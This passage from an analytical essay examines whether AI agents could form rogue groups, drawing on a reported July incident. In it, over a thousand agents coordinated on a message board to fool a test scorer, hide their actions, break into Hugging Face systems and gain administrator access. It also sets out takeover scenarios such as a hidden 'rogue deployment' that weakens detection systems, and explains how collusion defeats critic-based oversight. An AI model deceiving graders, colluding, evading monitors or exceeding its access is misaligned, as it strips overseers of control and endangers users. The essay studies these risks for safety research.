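| Trust | Acting on strangers' requests, often with little to lose | Keeping faith when betrayal would pay |
| Capability | Breaking into part of one company's systems | Withstanding governments and other AI systems |
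| Persistence | A board that came back, and an attack that lasted days | Surviving a determined search |

Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions gives the chance that all of them hold only if the conditions are independent. If each has a 30% chance, the product is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%. But one cause can produce several of the conditions. Training agents together, for example, can teach them to communicate, make them more willing to trust one another and make the group more capable.

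Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI companies develop agents in a way that makes each condition 90% likely, and a 75% chance that they do so in a way that makes each 10% likely. Each condition still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is

0.25 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.75 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 15%

This is about 60 times the first answer. Meeting one condition can also make another less likely, which lowers the overall chance. A large, capable group is easier to notice, and people who notice it may close its channels. It is therefore better to estimate the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones hold. In July, for example, copies of one model quickly trusted one another once they had a common aim and a channel.

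### Why groups might become more ambitious

Anderson argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious aims than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

*Formation* is about which agents look for help. An agent with an ambitious aim needs more computing power and access than one with a modest aim, so it is less likely to succeed alone and has more reason to recruit others. Anderson expects more capable agents to get stuck mostly on ambitious aims and to form groups to pursue them. The July agents looked for help because they were stuck, but their aim was modest and their tasks were impossible. If developers keep setting broken tasks, even very capable agents will get stuck on modest aims.

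*Drift* may make ambitious aims more common within a group. If agents sometimes pick up new aims, those with ambitious aims have more reason to spread them. Anderson considers this more speculative. In July, the agents' methods became far more ambitious within days, but their aim was still to pass a test. Anderson also says it is unclear whether ambitious aims spread more easily than others when agents try equally hard to spread them.

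*Selection* works through whatever shuts groups down. Suppose 5% of 10,000 groups are persistent and have a 90% chance of surviving each clean-up, while the rest have a 30% chance:

| Clean-ups | Persistent groups | Other groups | Persistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| 1 | 450 | 2,850 | 14% |
| 2 | 405 | 855 | 32% |
| 3 | 365 | 257 | 59% |

The surviving groups are more persistent on average, but there are fewer persistent groups than before. Clean-ups would therefore increase the danger only if the survivors grew or multiplied. Anderson suggests this could happen because accounts of the July attack will almost certainly enter the training data of future models, and repeated incidents could reinforce the tendency to form groups. He does not expect a large effect.

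He also infers that more persistent groups will be more ambitious, which doesn't necessarily follow. The message board came back repeatedly, but as far as the published evidence shows, its users were still mainly trying to get through their tests.

### Is the July attack halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was speaking for herself, not for METR or her fellow investigators.

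Cotra was comparing what agents had been willing to do before with what they would have to be willing to do to take over, not giving a 50% chance of a takeover. In the typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test so that its program would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked for days on ways to fool the scorer and hide what they had done. Cotra thinks another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to maintain a *rogue deployment*, a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without permission. She expects the most advanced agents to be capable of this by about the end of February 2027, but she is not predicting a takeover by that date.

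In the scenario she fears, the hidden group recruits newer models, tries to make them loyal to it and weakens the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to its agents, including developing new models, until the group controls the company. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the company's systems.

In her Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Ajeya Cotra says it is comforting that the July agents hardly thought about people at all. On 19 July, agents running on a later model were so conspicuous after gaining administrator access that OpenAI quickly shut them down. But Cotra thinks this carelessness could easily disappear, because the same models can act as a user's therapist and so understand people fairly well. She thinks that if the ExploitGym paper had said that people, not an AI system, would check the transcripts, the agents would probably have worked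 just as hard to deceive people.

Researchers could test this by changing that one detail and repeating the experiment with a model that is still available. The "halfway" estimate is hard to test, because nobody knows how willing agents would have to be to deceive and cooperate before they would attempt a takeover. Her scenario also requires people to miss the hidden group for a long time, even though an earlier incident gave them good reason to look for it.

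### A hive or a crew?

The AI safety researcher David Krueger leads Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, he compares a group of agents to a beehive. The bees all work for the hive's survival and reproduction, and he says it may be better to see them as having a single mind. CBS News adds that bees can divide up work without orders from the queen.

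The hive comparison is better at describing how the July agents organised than why they did. Most worker bees have no offspring, so their genes are passed on through the hive. AI agents do not automatically have a similar stake in their group. Developers can give them one by rewarding every agent for the group's result, but they can also train agents to beat one another, as Cotra points out. The July agents were also less devoted to their group than worker bees are. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they would accept a loss if it helped the others a great deal, but not if it helped them only a little.

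Krueger also compares the attack to removing prisoners' handcuffs to see what they do, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. That is a reason to expect agents to behave better in ordinary use, but the attack also shows what may happen if their safeguards fail.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 471* (2026) that he became much more worried about people losing a conflict with machines after reading about the July agents' communication and selflessness. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, is calmer. He told CBS News that television and the internet also brought dangers, and that people can keep control of AI if they regulate access to it and its use.

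### What limits a very large group

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems would not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. A huge population of AI systems with human-level skills could be enough, just as people should worry if a huge population of skilled humans on another planet could attack civilisation over the internet. *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* objects that the argument assumes the whole population can coordinate smoothly.

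That assumption matters because each added agent helps less as a group grows. If Toby Ord's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol applied to groups of any size, a million agents would finish a job 1,000 to 16,000 times as fast as one agent. Understanding AI notes that coordination may improve as companies get better at training agents together.

A secret group would also have to hide the computing power it used. Somebody would probably notice a bill as large as the one for the Navier–Stokes proof if nobody had ordered the work. The July agents had less to hide because OpenAI had given them large budgets for the test.

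Their narrow aim also limited the harm. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that the attack caused no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or customers, but that the harm could have been far greater if the agents had chosen a more critical target with weaker security. Agents trying only to pass a test could still do serious damage if they broke into a hospital's computers to look for the answers.

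### Can people arrange AI systems so that they do not collude?

The engineer Eric Drexler argued years before the attack that AI researchers had dismissed a promising approach to safety because they assumed that advanced AI systems would always collude. He believes people can get trustworthy answers from a set of systems even if they cannot trust any one of them, and he stresses that this does not depend on the systems having limited intelligence.

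In his design, several different systems propose answers to a question, and others with opposed aims look for errors. Each system gets only the information it needs and can communicate only through a few fixed channels. A deception fails if any critic exposes it.

If each of *k* critics has an independent chance *q* of exposing a deception, it survives with probability

(1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If ten critics each have an independent 20% chance of exposing a deception, it survives about 11% of the time. With 30 critics, it survives about 0.1% of the time. But if the critics are all copies that either expose the deception together or miss it together, it survives 80% of the time, however many there are.

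Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. Comparing them with the July board suggests why so many agents could join in:

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | The July board |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | More than a thousand |
| A plan that works without everyone | A plan that fails if anyone refuses | Refusals did not stop the work |
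| Similar systems | Varied systems with opposed aims | Mostly copies of one model |
| Free communication | A few fixed channels | A board open to all its users |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions made out of sight | Days of visible exchanges |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Much the same tasks and instructions |

The attack does not refute Drexler's argument, because five of the six conditions favoured collusion. The sixth, the number of participants, did not, but it offered little protection because nobody reported the group. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, had expected a conspiracy of AI systems to collapse as soon as one of them told a person. He now accepts that he underestimated how similarly copies of one model think.

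This argument concerns systems that answer separate questions, whereas today's agents may work for days and remember what others did. It also shows only that a safe arrangement is possible, not that companies will use it. Drexler thinks companies have ordinary business reasons to combine varied systems and have them criticise one another. But companies also want agents that cooperate well, and are training them to do so.

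Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, does not think varied aims would protect people from superintelligent systems. He expects twenty such systems to cooperate and leave humanity out, because people could not understand the systems' code well enough to take part in their agreements. Neither side has evidence about systems that intelligent. Today's leading models coordinate poorly with models that differ from them, which supports Drexler's view for now.

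### Whose side would AI systems take?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI systems would side with one another against people, even if they became powerful. In *Linkpost: Robin Hanson, Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a forum discussion of his views, another participant compares people to horses, which lost out to humans because they could not coordinate. Hanson replies that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out in horse society, each serving a particular horse, the way AI systems start out serving particular people and companies.

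Being the same kind of thing also doesn't give a group common interests. Left-handed people, for example, have rarely united against right-handed people. If two companies are in a legal dispute, each company's agents should help their own side and have no obvious reason to help the other's agents.

The other participant, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, answers by imagining an island called Atlantis. In 1500, its people have the technology of ancient Greece. They hire Europeans and buy modern goods from them, but their religion forbids them to learn how the goods work. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. The Europeans arrived as traders and servants on the islanders' terms, but Kokotajlo doubts that the islanders would still be in charge.

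The story shows that those who start out as servants may not stay loyal. But Kokotajlo chose newcomers who already had much in common, such as a home continent and ways of life different from the islanders'. Hanson asks whether agents built by rival companies would have anything similar to unite them.

### When division is the danger

Even if AI systems never unite against people, they could harm people by fighting one another. If the turf war Anthropic staged had happened on a hospital's server, patients could have suffered before the agents resolved their conflict. Kokotajlo says that a side in an AI war could gain an advantage by ignoring harm to bystanders.

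Human armies sometimes observe limits, such as sparing hospitals, because each side has hospitals of its own. Two opposing groups of AI agents might have nothing comparable that both want to protect, which would make such limits harder to agree on.

Rivalry may also lead people to give their agents more power. Suppose two companies use agents to defend their networks and attack each other's. A company that makes its agents wait for human approval is safer from its own agents' mistakes, but it reacts more slowly. The table gives invented values for one of the companies:

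| | Rival requires approval | Rival lets its agents act alone |
|---|---|---|
| This company requires approval | 3 | 1 |
| This company lets its agents act alone | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by letting its agents act alone, whatever its rival does. If both companies reason this way, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3. This is a collective action problem among people, and it can arise even if the agents have no aims of their own.

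The July attack showed that AI defenders can be useful but can also add to the risk. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* describes how Hugging Face used another AI system to defend itself. According to Cointelegraph's *Hugging Face Hack Exposes The Open-Weight AI Cybersecurity Paradox* (2026), it relied on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which are potentially dangerous too because they lack safety guardrails. The defending AI was working for people, so this was not a fight between two independent AI groups. But a defender under attack may accept risks it would normally avoid.

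### Do aims outlast a single task?

A group is much less dangerous if its purpose ends when its members finish their tasks. The July agents' main aim ended with their tests, but Cotra, drawing on OpenAI's report, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents running on a later model found the old board and completed one of its projects, loading altered versions of the programs they were supposed to attack. A project can therefore continue without any agent having a lasting aim, as long as later agents have similar tasks and can read what earlier ones wrote.

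The July agents also acquired things that might be useful later, such as better internet access, often without a specific plan for using them. This could be the beginning of a general tendency to seek more power, or sensible preparation for a hard task.

Researchers could help to tell these possibilities apart by letting agents pass their tests halfway through a group project and seeing whether they leave. If nearly all of them left, that would be good evidence that their aims were tied to the tests. But if later agents with unrelated, solvable tasks took up the project, even a sceptic should become more worried.

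### Would agents from different developers join forces?

There is little direct evidence on this question. Both models on the July board were OpenAI's. The short-lived price deals in Vending-Bench Arena show that different developers' models can collude, but not that they would keep cooperating when they could gain by breaking a deal.

Having different developers also does not seem to reliably prevent agents from siding with each other. In Chen's experiments, most of the OpenAI models rewarded a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group. An agent that is useful to another company's agents might therefore win them over. Understanding AI raises the question of what agents trained to collaborate will do when they meet agents on the internet that are not their peers. Those trained to collaborate might be tricked into working against their own users.

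The most informative test would give agents from two developers impossible tasks and a shared channel, then offer each a reward for exposing the other. If mixed groups kept their plans secret as often as groups of copies did, competition between developers would be a much less reliable protection. If they regularly reported one another, Hanson's view would look much stronger.

### Do shared weights create common interests?

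Copies of an AI model can come into conflict because they want the same thing, like identical twins who both want the front seat of a car when only one can have it. Two agents that each want their own program to run on a server will fight over it even though they think alike, as copies of Claude did in the turf war.

In July, by contrast, a method that worked for one agent could help the rest, so similar aims led to cooperation. Cotra compares this to 1,200 copies of one person in separate rooms, all facing the same threat. What one copy does is strong evidence of what the others will do. Copies may therefore all join a conspiracy, or all keep quiet about it, even if they don't care about one another.

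Whether copies of a model share interests or only act alike may make little difference to the danger people face, as long as the copies are in the same situation. It matters more when an agent has to give something up to help another. To test for shared interests, researchers could let an agent sacrifice part of its own score to help either a copy of itself or an equally useful agent running on a different model. They should hide the model names and control for writing style, so that agents do not respond to labels or familiar phrasing. If agents still sacrificed more for their copies, that would suggest a common interest. If they helped both equally, that would suggest that shared weights produce similar behaviour rather than a common interest.

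### Would rivals restrain one another or bargain at people's expense?

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems with their own property would have a reason to respect everyone's, because if one group could take people's property, every other group would have to fear losing its own. In a 2026 AXRP interview, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he adds that AI systems would come to rely on the property system and would not want to undermine it.

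Suppose two AI groups have $40 billion each and people have $20 billion. If the groups split the people's share, each gains $10 billion. But suppose that breaking the rules also creates a chance *s* that a group later loses its own $40 billion. Ignoring other costs, taking the money is worthwhile only if

10 > 40*s*

so *s* must be below 25%. Fear of being next protects people if each group thinks its own risk is higher than that. It fails if the groups can agree on a clear line between AI systems and people, and expect that line to hold.

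Kokotajlo thinks rivals would probably find such a line. European powers fought one another for centuries, but they also divided up much of the world and often left their local allies out of the deal. He expects people to become less useful as allies as AI systems gain power, which would give the systems less reason to include them.

AI systems might also be able to make agreements that people cannot. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that they could merge by combining their *utility functions*, which are numerical measures of how much a system values each outcome. If two systems have utility functions *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub>, they could build a successor that maximises

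*wU*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *w*)*U*<sub>2</sub>

where *w* is the weight they agree to give the first system's aims. Once the successor is in charge, neither system can easily break the agreement. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also describes a joint successor in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, and warns that AI systems could coordinate without including people. But today's language models have no known utility function to combine, and each system would need to verify what the successor was really built to do. Progress towards merging would probably be gradual, which would give people some chance to notice it.

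The small-scale evidence is mixed. The competing AI agents in Vending-Bench Arena both colluded and undercut one another, and neither behavior required them to care about the customers. Hugging Face's AI defenders are a better example of one AI system protecting people from others, but people had given that system its goal.

Rivalry between AI systems is therefore most likely to protect people when they control at least one capable side and reward it for exposing the others. It protects them much less when no person controls any of the rivals, because people then depend on the rivals failing to reach a deal. Researchers could test this by offering rival agents a secret bargain that benefits the agents but harms their users. If agents from different developers reliably refused the bargain and reported it, even when they believed nobody was watching, Kokotajlo's prediction would look weaker.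 If they accepted the bargain and kept to it, rivalry would be unreliable protection.
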